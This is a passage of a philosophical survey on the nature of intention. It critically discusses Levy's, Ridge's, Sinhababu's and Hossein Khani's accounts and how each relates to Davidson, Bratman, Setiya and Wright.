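Part of Levy's case is that the usual theories don't fit spontaneous actions. Bratman had suggested that someone who catches a ball without warning may be carrying out a standing policy of protecting himself from flying objects. Levy replies that a person could not have such a policy the first time she caught a flying object. He adds that a present intention doesn't seem to guide her as a plan would, because if she misses the ball she will usually just stop, without looking for another way to catch it. Levy's observation is fair, but it counts mainly against treating her intention as a plan, since what Searle calls an intention in action could last only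 the half-second it takes to reach for the ball.

Cases of paralysis raise an objection. A blindfolded woman tries to raise her arm, not knowing that it is numb and paralysed. She may be unable to tell her situation from that of someone who succeeds, which suggests that both are in the same state and that success just adds a movement. Levy answers that intentions differ in what they do, not in how they feel. A person whose action is going wrong usually tries again, chooses other means or gives up, while a person who is succeeding moves on to the next step. The two are alike only in rare cases like the blindfolded woman's, which in his view cannot show that the same state is present in every action.

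But a single state could have all these effects in different circumstances. A woman who intends to light a fire may be disposed to strike another match if the first goes out and to fetch a log if it doesn't. Levy replies that we would then lose some good explanations. We can explain why a chief executive is interviewing candidates by saying that she is expanding the business. The interviews are less likely if we know only that she intends to expand it, because her plans might have stalled and made her hesitate to hire anyone. Adding that the business is growing doesn't repair the explanation, since news of her intention might have provoked a hostile takeover that made it grow.

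The example shows that "she is expanding the business" is more informative than "she intends to", and perhaps that we cannot break it down into an intention and a result. It doesn't show that the intention is absent when she succeeds. Levy's approach draws on Timothy Williamson, who argued that we cannot analyse knowledge as belief plus something further, but still accepted that whoever knows something believes it. Similarly, someone could treat intentional action as basic and hold that everyone who acts intentionally is in a state of intending.

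Levy's account passes both of Setiya's tests. He compares an intention for the future to an entry in a mental diary, which the woman who plans to blink has made. The walker who took the wrong turn is botching his walk home by the shortest route. Levy defines an intention for the future as the state in virtue of which, if it lasts until the time comes, the person will either do the thing intentionally or botch it. The woman who intends to phone her brother at eight, but at eight stays in her chair, is a problem for this definition. She neither phones him nor seems to be botching a call. If doing nothing counts as botching an action, "botching" explains very little.

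Levy also holds that the diary entry disappears when the person starts to act, since the plan then no longer has a role. This is plausible for catching a bus but much less so for building a squirrel house over three weekends. Between weekends, the man is in the middle of the job and still needs his plan for the roof. Levy could say that he has a new entry for each remaining stage. But in Davidson's example of writing the word "action", the writer still needs a plan for the remaining letters after each one, and it is simpler to suppose that one intention lasts until the word is finished.

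### Back to desire and belief

Others accept that the man with the squirrel house is in some state, but think that state consists only of wants and beliefs. In "Humean Intentions" (1998), Michael Ridge proposed that a person intends to do something when, roughly, she wants to do it, believes she can, has no stronger want that she thinks conflicts with it, and wants not to deliberate about it further unless she learns something new.

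This explains several of Davidson's cases. The man with the lifelong yen for paint presumably wants more strongly to stay healthy, so he doesn't intend to drink any. Davidson wanted to go to London but wanted other things more. Ridge can also handle the two bookstores without claiming that one of them is better. The man doesn't want to visit the second store more than the first, and he can settle on the first by wanting to leave the question closed. But people also want to stop deliberating for other reasons. A man awake at two in the morning may want to stop thinking about whether to resign just because he needs to sleep. He may want to resign slightly more than he wants to stay and still not have made up his mind. On Ridge's account, he seems to intend to resign already.

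Neil Sinhababu's "The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything" (2013) defends a simpler reduction, on which a person intends something if she desires it and has a suitably related belief about means. Critics such as Setiya and Bratman had objected that desires and beliefs cannot explain how people know what they are doing, how they choose the reasons for which they act, or why forming an intention ends deliberation. Sinhababu argues that his account explains why these things happen when they do, and why they sometimes don't. If he is right, explaining intention requires nothing beyond what Davidson had already assumed in 1963.

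A reduction of this kind still has to distinguish a man who intends to build a squirrel house from one who merely likes the idea and knows how to build one. The natural answer, that the first man's desire is strong enough to lead to action, requires a way to judge the desire's strength before he acts. Davidson complained in 1973 that we seem to have no way of telling which want is overriding except by seeing what the person does, and someone who only intends to act hasn't yet done anything. The reductionist can look instead, as Bratman does, at what the man thinks about, what he notices and what he refuses to give up. But then the reductionist is using Bratman's description of what intentions do to test whether the desire is strong enough, and has to explain why a desire would do all of that.

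### Judging that one intends

Hossein Khani (2022), by contrast, reads Davidson as treating intention as irreducible. He models this reading on Crispin Wright's view that people's judgements about their own intentions determine what they intend. According to Wright, if a woman has the concept of intention, is attentive and isn't deceiving herself, she intends to paint the fence if and only if she judges that she does. Wright presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless their behaviour or their other avowals give evidence that they are.

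Davidson's own equation is different, because he takes the woman's judgement to be that *painting the fence is desirable*. The concept of intention appears on only one side of it, which looks like the reduction Davidson said he had not achieved.

Hossein Khani's main solution relies on Davidson's 1985 statement that an all-out judgement "is not distinct from the intention: it is identical with it". He argues that if the two are identical, we may use "intended" and "desirable outright" interchangeably, and rewrite the equation so that the woman judges *that she intends* to paint the fence.

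The substitution fails because Davidson identified the intention with the whole judgement that painting is desirable, not with what the judgement is about. If we replace the whole judgement with "she intends to paint the fence", we get the trivially true "she intends to paint the fence if and only if she intends to paint the fence". To get Wright's equation, we would have to replace "painting the fence is desirable" with "I intend to paint the fence" *inside* her judgement, but these are different thoughts, since the first is about a fence and the second is about herself.

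The difference matters most for people who don't reflect on their own minds. A small child may intend to climb onto a chair before she has any concept of intention. Wright's equation applies only to people who have the concept, so it does not explain what makes it true that she intends to climb. Davidson would have to credit her with some judgement in favour of climbing, which may already be a lot to ask of a small child, but not with a judgement about her own intentions. Hossein Khani's reading is better as a proposal about how adults know what they intend than as an account of what Davidson thought intending is.
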